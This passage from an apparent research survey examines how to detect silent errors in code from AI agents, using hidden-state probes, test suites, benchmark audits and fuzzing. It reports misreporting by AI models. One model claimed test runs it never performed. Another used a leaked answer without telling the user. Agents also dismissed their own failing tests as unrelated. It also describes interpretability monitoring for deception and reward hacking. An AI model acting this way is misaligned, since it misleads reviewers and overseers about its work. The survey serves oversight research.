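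2. Run the tests and keep only the edited programs that fail. This left 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.
3. Have a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, refactor the broken programs by changing things like variable names while keeping the bug.
4. Run the tests again and keep a refactored copy only if it fails in the same way as the program it came from. This left 9,585 and 1,262 copies.

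The refactored copies are there to stop the direction from relying on surface details. The researchers then tested each direction on new mutated programs and on the original choice among four candidates. All these figures use the difference of averages:

| Test | Benchmark | From real failed attempts | From mutations | From mutations and refactored copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New mutated programs | BigCodeBench | – | 83.3% | 81.7% |
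| New mutated programs | HumanEval | – | 71.6% | 71.1% |
| Four candidates | BigCodeBench | 56.7% | 19.6% | 19.0% |
| Four candidates | HumanEval | 52.8% | 47.6% | 48.5% |

On BigCodeBench, a direction that distinguishes a correct program from a broken copy does worse than chance when choosing among independently written programs, even though the tasks come from the same benchmark. On HumanEval, it keeps most of its accuracy. The refactored copies make almost no difference to either result.

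Part of the loss comes from picking the wrong layer. Choosing the layer using BigCodeBench's real candidates instead of the mutated pairs raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. The best possible layer reached 36.8%, compared with 61.6% for a direction from real failed attempts. Using every mutated program instead of one per task raised accuracy on new mutations to 85.9% but left accuracy on real candidates at 19.1%.

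One possible explanation is that the direction detects code to which the model assigns low likelihood. A random edit usually makes a good program less likely, and the edited program would often remain unlikely after refactoring, so such a direction would do well on mutations. But on BigCodeBench the models assigned the correct candidate the lowest likelihood, so the same direction would tend to mark it as incorrect. This would account for a score below 25%. On HumanEval, where likelihood alone did about as well as guessing, the direction should do less badly, and it does. Ribeiro and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but a simple test would be to compare the direction's scores with the likelihood of each mutated program.

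The mutations may also be unrealistic, because the researchers checked that each edit made sense for the types involved but not that it resembled a mistake a model would make. Either way, on this evidence, planting bugs in good code isn't a reliable way to train an internal check, though it's attractive because it provides unlimited training data.

### Whether models represent correctness as such

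If a model had a single general direction for correctness, the directions found from planted bugs and from real failures should be roughly the same, and each should work on the other's test. On BigCodeBench, this fails badly in the one case Ribeiro and colleagues tried. They conclude that the direction depends on the examples and settings used to find it, not on the model alone. That seems right, so a good score on one benchmark doesn't establish that a direction tracks correctness.

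Another possibility is that these directions follow what the model *believes* is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, which answered maths problems and questions about film actors and then judged their own answers. To separate belief from truth, Lu looked at the cases where a model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. A direction built from right and wrong answers in one subject usually ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in the other.

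Lu's experiment doesn't involve code, and it deliberately selects cases where belief and truth conflict. But if a correctness score for code also follows the model's belief when it conflicts with the truth, that would be a serious limitation. An agent that submits a silent error has usually given no sign of doubting it, and a check based on the model's belief would approve the change.

The mutation experiment, however, used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which write much worse code than current agents. These models may represent many separate signs of bad code but not correctness in general, which a stronger model might represent. The failure of one direction also doesn't prove that the information is missing, because correctness may be spread over several directions, layers and tokens, with different bugs showing up in different places.

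The results from larger models only modestly support the first part of the reply. In Campos and colleagues' experiment, the signal about individual attempts had an AUC of 0.781 for gpt-oss-20b, but this fell to 0.623 in a new programming language. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the signal was weak from the start. Neither model cleanly tests the effect of size, because both use only a few billion of their parameters for each token. No comparable results exist for the largest models.

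There is better evidence that a single fixed direction is too crude. In *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection*, Vu, Bui and colleagues (2025) trained probes on MBPP and tested them on HumanEval. The most useful token was the last one in the response for DeepSeek Coder and Magicoder, but the last one in the code for CodeLlama. Their method, AutoProbe, learns which layers and tokens to use for each model, and it outperformed fixed-position probes. In *Risk Assessment Framework for Code LLMs via Leveraging Internal States*, Huang and Nishikino (2025) used sparse autoencoder features to find the faulty lines in incorrect programs. They report that a classifier trained on Python labels also worked on Java, although it starts from programs already known to be wrong.

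Instead of a single direction, Campos and colleagues used a form of activation patching to find a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls whether the model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked if a program is correct. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe on this part best predicted whether the model's *answer* was right in a new language, with an AUC of 0.73 compared with 0.67 for an ordinary probe. But it was no better than simpler methods at predicting whether the *program* was right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping this part between two programs changed the answer as intended more than 90% of the time, yet a probe on it predicted correctness no better than a probe on a random part of the same size.

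Asking the model whether a program is correct is a strong baseline. The probability that Qwen3-Coder gave to "Yes" predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.76 in both familiar and new languages, while the ordinary probe fell from 0.88 in familiar languages to 0.79 in new ones. The probe still did better when all problems were pooled. But when Campos and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem in a new language, the "Yes" probability did best of the methods they tested, with an AUC of 0.63.

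## Reading an agent's hidden states while it edits a repository

A coding agent sees only parts of a repository, whereas a model writing a single function sees the whole program. The agent also edits those parts over dozens of steps and reads test results along the way. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) tested whether probes still work in this setting.

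They ran a simple agent program, mini-swe-agent, with two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2. The tasks were all 500 in SWE-bench Verified and all 731 in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that includes languages other than Python. Each model attempted each task up to ten times, for a total of 22,714 runs. The median run had 52 steps and two edits. The experiment worked like this:

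1. Save the code after every edit and run the benchmark's tests on it.
2. Record the hidden state at every fifth token the model writes, at five of its 40 layers.
3. Label each hidden state according to the current version of the code. Before the first edit, that is the original repository.
4. Train a separate linear probe for each property on some of the tasks, and test it on the others.

The researchers probed four properties: whether the code parses or compiles, whether it passes all the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and whether it breaks a test that used to pass. The table gives the AUC at the best layer. The figures in brackets are for probes trained on the other benchmark.

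| Property | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 0.57 (0.55) | 0.78 (0.53) | 0.59 (0.53) | 0.74 (0.56) |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 (0.67) | 0.73 (0.65) | 0.83 (0.78) | 0.83 (0.77) |
| Fewer failing tests | 0.71 (0.62) | 0.72 (0.65) | 0.81 (0.77) | 0.84 (0.78) |
| Breaks a passing test | 0.68 (0.62) | 0.75 (0.63) | 0.72 (0.67) | 0.79 (0.75) |

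The middle layers usually gave the best results. For Qwen on Verified, the AUC for passing all tests was 0.65 at layer 1, 0.83 at layer 31 and 0.75 at layer 40. Apart from the parsing probes, most probes lost less than 0.10 AUC when moved to the other benchmark, so they can't depend entirely on details of particular tasks.

As a control, Silva and colleagues shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probes, and AUC fell to about 0.50. The hidden states must therefore contain information related to the real labels, but that information need not be about code quality. AUC would also fall to about 0.50 for a probe that only detected hard tasks, because shuffling breaks the link between task difficulty and the labels.

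In the parsing results on Pro, Laguna's first layer already gives an AUC of 0.76, almost as high as its best layer. A first-layer state contains little beyond the current token and some crude information about the text before it. That may be enough to tell TypeScript from Python, but it is hardly enough to judge whether an edited project compiles. The probe may have learned only which languages the check tends to fail in, which would explain why it is almost useless on Verified, where the tasks are in Python.

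### Whether the agent has edited anything yet

The labels for the other three properties have a more basic problem, which is that they are always false before the first edit. Every task starts with at least one failing test, so "passes all tests" is false, and "fewer failing tests" and "breaks a passing test" are false because the code hasn't changed. A probe can therefore do well by detecting whether the agent has edited the code yet, which is easy to tell from the text of the run.

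Suppose half of the recorded tokens come before the first edit, and half of the later ones belong to a program that passes. Two thirds of the tokens labelled "fails" then come from before the first edit. A score that is 1 after the first edit and 0 before it would rank a passing token above those, and tie with the rest. Counting ties as half, its AUC is

$$\frac{2}{3} \times 1 + \frac{1}{3} \times 0.5 \approx 0.83$$

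These proportions are invented, and the real ones will differ between models and benchmarks. But the example shows that a probe can reach an AUC of 0.83 without any information about whether an edit is right. Testing the probes only on tokens after the first edit would remove this clue, and testing them only on the final version of each run would be closer to what a reviewer needs.

### Whether the probe recognises hard tasks

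Task difficulty could also raise the scores, as it did for probes on single programs. The pooled AUC is a weighted average of two figures, one for pairs from the same task and one for pairs from different tasks:

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUC}_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{different}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same task. With 100 equally represented test tasks, $\lambda$ would be about 1%, so the pooled figure would hardly change even if the probe performed at chance within each task.

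Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, closely reconstructed a published experiment in which a probe predicted, after only four tokens, whether a model's solution to a maths problem would be right. On solutions by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the probe had an AUC of 0.849 pooled across problems, but only 0.496 when comparing solutions to the same problem. Bulut also scored 192,315 solutions by the much larger DeepSeek-R1 using only the success rate of the model's other attempts at the same problem, which gave an AUC of 0.873.

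A probe might get some of this benefit by recognising the project. Silva and colleagues kept all runs of a task on the same side of the split but didn't do the same for repositories, so a probe could learn that tasks from one project usually fail. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a predictor that gave every task the average difficulty of its benchmark reached an AUC of 0.806, though it couldn't distinguish any two tasks in the same benchmark. Much of that score came from knowing which agents were stronger, which doesn't apply here because each probe covers only one model. The transfer between benchmarks also suggests that recognising projects is at most part of the explanation.

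Silva and colleagues don't report a within-task AUC or a baseline that uses only the task description. They ran up to ten attempts per task, so their data should be enough to compute both.

Even in comparisons within the same task, a probe's score may reflect timing as well as correctness. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, from models that run the same layers several times. In one set, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of pairs. In a second set, it did so in 76% of the pairs where the wrong answer came earlier in the text, but in only 52% of the other pairs. A probe on a coding agent could pick up similar clues, such as how many steps the agent has taken and how recently it ran a test.

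### Predicting the program 50 steps ahead

Silva and colleagues' most surprising claim is that the hidden states also contain information about code that the agent has not written yet. They trained new probes to predict the label $k$ steps later, for every $k$ up to 50. These are approximate figures for Laguna on whether the program passes all tests:

| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
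| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

They call this reach the agent's "latent programming horizon" and put it at roughly 25 steps. But a program's label changes only when the agent edits the code, and the median run has two edits. The label ten steps ahead is therefore often the same as the current one, so a probe that detects only the current label can seem to predict later ones. A stricter test would check whether the probe predicts the change, using only cases where the next edit changes the label.

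The choice of tokens may also explain much of the decline. The researchers left out the last 50 steps of each run so that they could use the same tokens at every distance. Runs stop at 100 steps, so the remaining tokens all come from the first 50, and many must come before the first edit. Detecting that edit is therefore an especially good clue to the label at zero steps ahead. This would explain why Laguna's AUC is higher here than in the main experiment, where it was 0.73 on both benchmarks. At 50 steps ahead, every label describes the code at step 51 or later, when most agents have edited something, so the clue helps much less.

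The low figures at 50 steps are also some evidence against task difficulty as the main explanation. A task's difficulty doesn't change during a run, so a probe that could read difficulty from these hidden states should still do well 50 steps ahead. On Verified, the probe barely beats guessing. Bulut's result also counts against difficulty, because the pooled AUC fell from 0.849 after four tokens to about 0.55 after 32, as if information about the problem faded while the model wrote. However, runs shorter than 50 steps drop out of the lookahead experiment, and those probably include many of the easier tasks. That would leave less variation in difficulty for a probe to detect.

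Nobody has measured how much task difficulty raised these scores. On the available evidence, the first edit looks like at least as big a problem.

### When the labels come from tests

The benchmark's tests also limit what a probe can learn. Two of the four properties are whether the code compiles and whether a change breaks an existing test. A project can check both by running the compiler and the tests, so a probe for them could at best give a warning earlier or with less computation. A probe for "passes all tests" could add more, because that property includes hidden tests that neither the agent nor the project has.

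Take the odd-position loop again, and suppose a project's only test uses the list [3, 3], which the wrong loop passes. There are two cases:

- **The probe's training labels came from stricter tests.** If those tests included [5, 8, 7, 1], similar loops in the training data had the label "fails". The probe could learn to flag them, and could then warn about this loop even though the project's own test passes.
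- **The training tests had the same gap.** Similar loops then had the label "passes", and training taught the probe to treat them as correct. It would flag this loop only by luck, for instance if the hidden state resembled those of errors that the tests did catch.

It would therefore make sense to train such a probe on projects with thorough tests and apply it to projects with weak ones. The transfer results are the closest evidence that this could work, with AUCs of 0.77 and 0.78 for Qwen. But those figures cover every stage of a run, including steps where the agent has just read the output of a failing test. The hidden state presumably reflects that failure, and a warning at that point is no use. The relevant cases for silent errors are final patches that pass the agent's own tests. Silva and colleagues don't report whether the probe can pick out which of these patches fail the hidden tests.

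OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that hidden tests can also be too strict. A probe trained on labels from such tests would learn to classify some correct patches as wrong.

A model might represent "this is correct" and "this will pass the tests" separately, particularly if its training rewarded it for passing tests. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) looks for separate directions for these two judgments, and a third for reasoning about how to exploit the scoring. It shows the model a fixed solution at different points in training, so that the probe can't simply detect what the model is writing. To tell the first two directions apart, researchers need solutions that pass a flawed test but fail a better one. Silva and colleagues use only one set of tests, so their probe can't separate correctness from passing the tests.

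### Information the model has but doesn't use

An agent may leave a bug in place even when a probe can detect it, because the model doesn't necessarily use the information the probe reads. Silva and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't settle whether the model uses it. They suggest steering the model along a probe's direction to see whether the agent's edits change.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, studied this gap between readable and usable information in much simpler programs. They tested sixteen models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on six families of short Python programs, all with a single digit as the answer. In simplified form, one prompt looks like this:

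```python
a, b = 3, 4
for i in range(4):
    a, b = b, a + 1
# The value of a is "
```

The answer is 5. At each layer, the researchers applied two tests to the hidden state at the last token. The first was an ordinary probe trained to predict the digit. The second was a form of activation patching, in which they copied the hidden state into a run on the last line without the program. If the remaining layers then produced 5 as the most likely output, the hidden state contained the answer in a form the model itself could use.

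In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the answer became readable an average of 10.7 layers before it became usable. Across the sixteen models, the average gap ranged from 24% to 42% of the model's depth.

Many answers never appeared in the output. The table shows the results for three of the six families, again with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It leaves out the few programs whose answer was never readable.

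| Programs | Usable, and the output was right | Usable, but the output was wrong | Never usable, settled on a wrong digit | Never usable, no clear favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along unchanged | 70.8% | 13.8% | 5.4% | 9.9% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 26.2% | 35.6% | 11.5% | 26.7% |
| Nested function calls | 27.7% | 28.9% | 3.8% | 39.6% |

In the arithmetic programs, the most common problem was that later layers lost an answer the model could already have used. In nested function calls, the answer more often failed to become usable.

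To check that these differences were real, Chen and colleagues copied earlier hidden states into later layers. This restored the right output for an average of 47.8% of the programs where the model had lost a usable answer. Where the answer had been readable but never usable, and no answer clearly led, copying restored 22–38%, depending on the family. It also left 84–100% of already correct outputs intact, so it wasn't just disrupting the model's answers.

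The first test sometimes counts lucky guesses, because it treats an answer as readable at the first layer where the probe is right, and the probe has only ten digits to choose from. Chen and colleagues found that their main results held when they required the readouts to be right at two or three layers in a row. The second test misses some usable answers. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B never passed it, the final output was still right 17.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

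Holding the value of `a` is very different from holding the information that a patch is wrong, and these models are smaller than those Silva and colleagues used. Still, the experiment shows that information readable from a model's hidden states can fail to affect its output, even in a five-line program.

A probe can help a monitor only when the agent's hidden states contain signs that its code is wrong and the agent submits the patch anyway. If the agent acts on those signs, it will often fix the bug, leaving nothing to warn about. Steering could show whether the agent uses a signal, but the probe could still be useful if steering had no effect.

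### Internal readings from Anthropic's strongest models

Outside researchers depend on what developers publish about the strongest closed models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one method, a natural language autoencoder, which produces a plain English description of the model's internal state at a single token. A Claude-based investigator then looks for places where these descriptions differ from what the model wrote.

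In one coding session, the model rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game in two versions and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no way to run code. The descriptions at the tokens of that claim included the phrases "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary".

This kind of false assurance could lead a reviewer to approve a bad change. But the error in this example is an invented test result, and the new code itself may have been fine. A simple check of the session log would also have caught the invented result, since the log contains no test run. The descriptions are also generated by a trained network, so they could be plausible but inaccurate.

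The examples are also highly selected. Anthropic applied the method mostly to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, from an early version of the model, and it gives no rate of missed errors or false alarms. Anthropic also reports in the card that the model sometimes acts as if a hidden grader were checking its work. This could matter for code written to satisfy tests, but the detailed example is an emotional support conversation.

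Anthropic's April 2026 card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers large-scale monitoring of the model's internal activity during training. *Section 4b*, from a set of outside notes on the card, describes a system that used sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (getting a high score without properly doing the task). The system flagged transcripts where one of these features was in its top 1% of activity, then grouped those transcripts and filtered them for worrying behavior. *Reward Hacking*, from the same notes, reports that internal signs of negative emotion came before some of the reward hacking. *White-Box Interpretability* lists a feature for "unsafe/risky code patterns", which is the closest to ordinary coding mistakes, but doesn't report how well it identifies bad code.

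Anthropic has since begun to report how often an internal reading appears. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the readings linked an internal state to a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts in Anthropic's behavioral audit scored 6 or more for awareness of being tested. A similar score for code that the model internally treats as wrong would be more useful for predicting silent errors, especially if Anthropic compared it with hidden tests.

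None of these readings measures how well internal states predict ordinary bugs, but Anthropic has coding tasks that would suit a first test of detecting shortcuts. In these tasks, the answer has leaked into the repository, and Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic can already tell from the transcripts which runs used the leaked answer, so it could check how many of those runs the internal readings identify, and how often they wrongly flag runs in which the model solved the problem itself.

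## What test suites catch and miss

Most of the probes in the earlier sections were trained using test results as labels for correct and incorrect code. A project can also run the tests directly, without access to the model. But a passing test is often weak evidence that a change is correct, especially when the same agent wrote both.

### What a passing test proves

A test runs some code on one input and passes if the result matches an expected value. A test can miss a defect in three ways.

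A test suite may miss an error because it never runs the faulty code. One SWE-bench Verified task changes how `escape()` formats its output in Django, a Python web framework. A complete fix also has to update `urlize()`, which processes web addresses. *Probe to Generate* (2026) shows that a patch without this update still passes, because the developers' test never calls `urlize()`.

The test may run the faulty code on an input where the defect makes no difference, such as [3, 3] for the odd-position loop. In another Django task, the code has to convert a database password to text before passing it to another program. The original test used only a password that was already text. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 agent patches that left out the conversion and still passed.

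Or the expected value may be wrong, as when an agent's own test expects 1 for [5, 8, 7, 1].

Many projects measure coverage, the share of lines of code that their tests run. Coverage can reveal untested code, but not poorly chosen inputs or wrong expected values.

### Tests that repeat the agent's misreading

An agent that misreads a task can write the same misreading into its tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a common-mode failure, in which two things built from one interpretation fail on the same inputs. The tests that followed a misleading comment, described earlier, are an example.

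Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model wrote ten programs for each of about 2,300 Python problems from three benchmarks, including MBPP and BigCodeBench. If any of the ten were wrong, the researchers kept the faulty program that failed the fewest reference tests. They then asked the same model to write new tests, either from the task description alone or after seeing the faulty code. A test counted as detecting the bug if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

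Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the bugs, and tests written after the faulty code detected about 14%. Coverage was above 95% in both cases, so the gap probably comes from the expected values in the tests. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the faulty behavior less often than the others, yet they caught more bugs. In the running example, both kinds of test might use [5, 8, 7, 1] as input, but a model with the wrong loop already in its context is more likely to write 1 as the expected value.

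Giving the task description to a model that already had the code raised detection by only 1.9 points. Asking the model to reason first or check its own tests didn't close the gap either, and on MBPP even deliberately vague descriptions alone worked better than descriptions accompanied by the code.

It therefore makes sense to have an agent write tests in a fresh session that contains only the task. But even these tests missed three quarters of the bugs, partly because the researchers chose bugs that were hard to detect. The same model can also repeat its misreading of the task in a fresh session. Developing tests and code together helps little if the agent can revise both. In most of the failures that *TDD-Agent* (2026) analyses, the final code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's.

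### Features built in stages

*FeatureArc* measures how much an agent's own tests reveal in larger projects. Its developers took 73 features from the histories of 53 open-source repositories in four programming languages and divided each feature into 2 to 10 stages, for a total of 263 stages. For one feature, the first stage adds a function that starts a run, the second adds a function that starts a run and waits for it to finish, and the third adds file uploads.

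At each stage, the agent receives a description of the required behavior and the exact names to use, and builds on its own earlier code. Hidden tests then check the code, but the agent never sees the test results. Ten agents, including ones built on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, attempted every task.

The agents ended 73.8% of stages with their own tests passing. This made very little difference to the chance that the new behavior was correct:

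| Stages | Passed the hidden tests for new behavior |
|---|---|
| All stages | 50.4% |
| Agent's own tests passed at the end | 52.7% |
| Agent's own tests failed at the end | 45.2% |
| Agent's tests covered every requirement | 54.9% |
| Agent's tests covered only some requirements | 42.1% |

These percentages also show that self-tests detect failures poorly. Ten agents each attempted 263 stages, and 1,304 of the 2,630 attempts failed the hidden tests. About 920 of those failures (70%) ended with the agent's own tests passing, and only about 200 (15%) ended with them failing. A failing self-test therefore has a recall of 15%, and its precision of 55% is only slightly above the overall failure rate of about 50%.

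The agents' tests are still useful. An agent usually edits its code until its tests pass, so the bugs those tests caught are gone by the end of the stage. The table describes only the bugs that remain.

Which requirements the tests covered was more informative than whether the tests passed. When attempts at the same stage were compared, those with tests for every requirement passed the hidden tests 50.4% of the time, and those with tests for only some requirements passed 38.5% of the time. But each comparison is between different agents, and a stronger agent may write both better tests and better code.

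The hidden tests seem to have been fair. The researchers examined 60 stages in which the agent's tests covered every requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. In all 60, the first failed expectation was stated in the specifications or followed from them or the existing code. Some failures were less subtle. In 18% of all failures, the hidden tests didn't compile, most often because the agent had omitted or changed a name or type.

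In 94.9% of the stages that came right after a failed one, agents never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, so detection was the main difficulty. Agents passed the hidden tests for new behavior 70.2% of the time after a successful stage and 22.6% of the time after a failed one. They passed 62.7% of first stages but completed 28.5% of whole features.

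In 321 of 367 cases, the agents also dismissed a failure in their own tests as unrelated to their change or older than it. They checked this by running the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those cases. Some of these explanations were presumably right, since 45.2% of the stages with failing self-tests passed the hidden tests.

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found much the same with ten recent agents on 280 sequences of 20 requests in Python projects. Passing self-tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake, and on average the agents completed 51% of the sequences. Requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, but this only partly explains why agents fail more often after one. The same request failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often when it built on an unnoticed mistake than when it built on the developers' own code.

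### Security repairs that pass

In the 170 vulnerable patches that Bai and colleagues confirmed, the agent left out a defence, wrote a weak one or added a new flaw.

| Type | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 (48.2%) | The agent keeps the dangerous shell command described earlier |
| Introduction | 52 (30.6%) | The agent writes a secret signing key into the code |
| Inadequacy | 36 (21.2%) | The agent restricts file access by comparing paths as plain text |

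A weak defence can pass ordinary tests. For example, code that only checks whether a path begins with `/files/user1` blocks `/files/admin` but allows `/files/user10`.

Bai and colleagues conclude that better coverage alone is unlikely to eliminate these errors. That seems right, because harmless inputs can run every line of a vulnerable program. But a test with a malicious input could expose the shell command, and one with the path `/files/user10` could expose the weak path check. Testing the program's output can't reveal the signing key, because the output is the same whether the key is in the code or stored safely elsewhere, so finding it requires examining the code.

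The 170 cases may not include every vulnerability, because the researchers reviewed by hand only the 252 patches that a static analyser or a risk score had flagged.

The errors often recurred across agent frameworks. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven frameworks left the same type of weakness, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 cases. All seven frameworks used GPT-4o-mini, so the recurrence could come from the model or from the shared tasks and prompts.

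### When the benchmark's tests are wrong

Hidden tests can also be too weak. Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that had passed the hidden tests, all by the 30 leading agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. They then wrote additional tests with GPT-5. Of the patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of the new tests were too strict. The researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand, found 53 whose new tests required details specific to the reference fix, and corrected them. Ignoring every rejection on those 53 tasks still leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%. Yu and colleagues call 10.6% (53 of 500) the false-negative rate, but *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that this is the share of tasks affected, not the share of valid patches rejected. So 15–20% is a reasonable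 estimate of how many accepted patches were wrong, though some of the patches counted as wrong may be correct.

In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic, 35 were incomplete and only one had an off-by-one error. In an earlier audit, *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), faulty extra changes accounted for 36.4% of the patches judged certainly incorrect. A reviewer might therefore look closely at edits that go beyond the request.

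Other audits looked for tests that reject correct code. In the SWE-bench Verified audit described earlier, OpenAI found that 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required details missing from the description, and 18.8% had tests for functionality that the description didn't mention. One task describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three bugs.

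*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) covers all 500 tasks and flags 117 of them for tests that demand more than the task specifies. The problem is concentrated in the harder tasks:

| Estimated time to fix | Tasks flagged | Solved, if flagged | Solved, if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 58% | 16% | 68% |

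The last two columns are averages over the top 30 submissions. On the longest tasks, a failed hidden test may therefore be as much evidence of a flawed test as of a faulty patch.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after another audit. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an agent-assisted review found 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks broken, and a review by software engineers found 249. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers.

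Those rates look low next to the result from Yu and colleagues, whose new tests lowered scores on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks by an average of 16.5 points. The difference may come from the method. Reading a test suite can reveal obvious gaps, but subtle ones may appear only when someone writes another test and a patch fails it.

### What maintainers reject

A project's maintainers can judge a patch without relying on its tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude 4.5 Sonnet. All but 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

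Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them 47 human fixes that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

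That half is not a rate of silent errors. The maintainers rejected some patches for not fixing the issue or for breaking other code, but others for poor style. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would. And the maintainers couldn't run the project's automated checks, which might have changed some decisions.

The maintainers also reviewed the 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. They found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one issue. The sample is small, but it suggests that many patches rejected by an overly strict test also have other problems.

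### The case for tests

Despite these gaps, tests have practical advantages over internal checks. They work on code from closed models such as Claude Opus 5.5. A failing test also gives the developer an input that reproduces the problem, whereas a probe gives only a score.

When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that verification had failed and let them attempt one repair, average completion rose from 51% to 59% of the request sequences. For the two models they studied further, naming the failing test once worked about as well as three rounds of feedback that didn't name it. Review by another agent was a poor substitute for verification, because the models' judgments of finished code were right only 53% of the time.

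The share of sequences in which an agent broke a working test also increased by 3 to 9 points with the repairs. When the researchers wrongly rejected one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most 2 points, but when they rejected half of all correct submissions, most of the benefit disappeared. This suggests that an internal check with some false alarms could also be useful if it prompts the agent to look again.

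Developers can also make test suites stronger. Yu and colleagues did so in three steps:

1. GPT-5 writes new tests from the issue, the reference fix and the existing tests.
2. It adds tests for relevant lines that the first batch didn't run.
3. It writes patches that look plausible and pass the original tests but are wrong, then adds tests to reject them.

For the odd-position loop, the third step would mean deliberately starting the loop at 1, noticing that [3, 3] still passes, and adding [5, 8, 7, 1]. It contributed more than the extra coverage:

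| Tests in use | Tasks where a passing patch now fails | Average fall in agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 198 | 11.3 points |
| All three steps | 251 | 14.6 points |

The process cost $4.98 for each task whose tests it strengthened. Checking tests by hand takes longer. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a repaired, 642-task version of the benchmark, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing suspected faults. They validated each repair by having the task solved again blind.

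The main limitation of Yu and colleagues' method is that it needs a correct reference fix, which a project doesn't have when an agent proposes a new change. Using the agent's own patch as the reference would build its mistakes into the tests. So the 19.8% is how many wrong patches stronger tests can catch when a correct fix is known. A project would probably catch fewer before a merge.

Training with stronger tests may also reduce the number of errors agents make. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) strengthened 4,909 sets of tests that had been loose enough for agents to pass without fixing the bug. It then trained two models on the same tasks, one with the original tests and one with the stronger ones. The model trained with the stronger tests scored 59.1 after 200 steps, while the other scored no higher than 55.5 up to step 350.

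## Fuzzing and property-based testing of agent-written code

A hand-written test such as [3, 3] can miss the bug in the odd-position loop, but a fuzzer tries thousands of generated inputs, many of which make the loop return a wrong answer. The fuzzer still needs an oracle to check each answer, and supplying one is usually the hard part.

### How fuzzing works

A typical fuzzer repeats these steps:

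1. Take a few sample inputs and make new ones by changing them at random, or build inputs from a set of rules.
2. Run the program on each new input.
3. Record which parts of the code ran.
4. If an input reached code that no earlier input had reached, keep it and make further variations of it.
5. If the run failed, save the input and report it.

Steps 3 and 4 help the fuzzer get past a program's early checks. If a program rejects any file that doesn't begin with a certain marker, almost every random file fails that check. Once one file passes, the fuzzer can build on it.

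This doesn't help with the odd-position loop. The list [3, 3] already runs every line, and no list of whole numbers makes the program crash, so a fuzzer that reports only crashes would find nothing.

If the fuzzer also runs a correct program on each list and compares the answers, the two programs will disagree on about 93% of random four-item lists of numbers from 0 to 99. Most of the other lists contain only even numbers. Two or three random lists are therefore almost certain to expose the bug.

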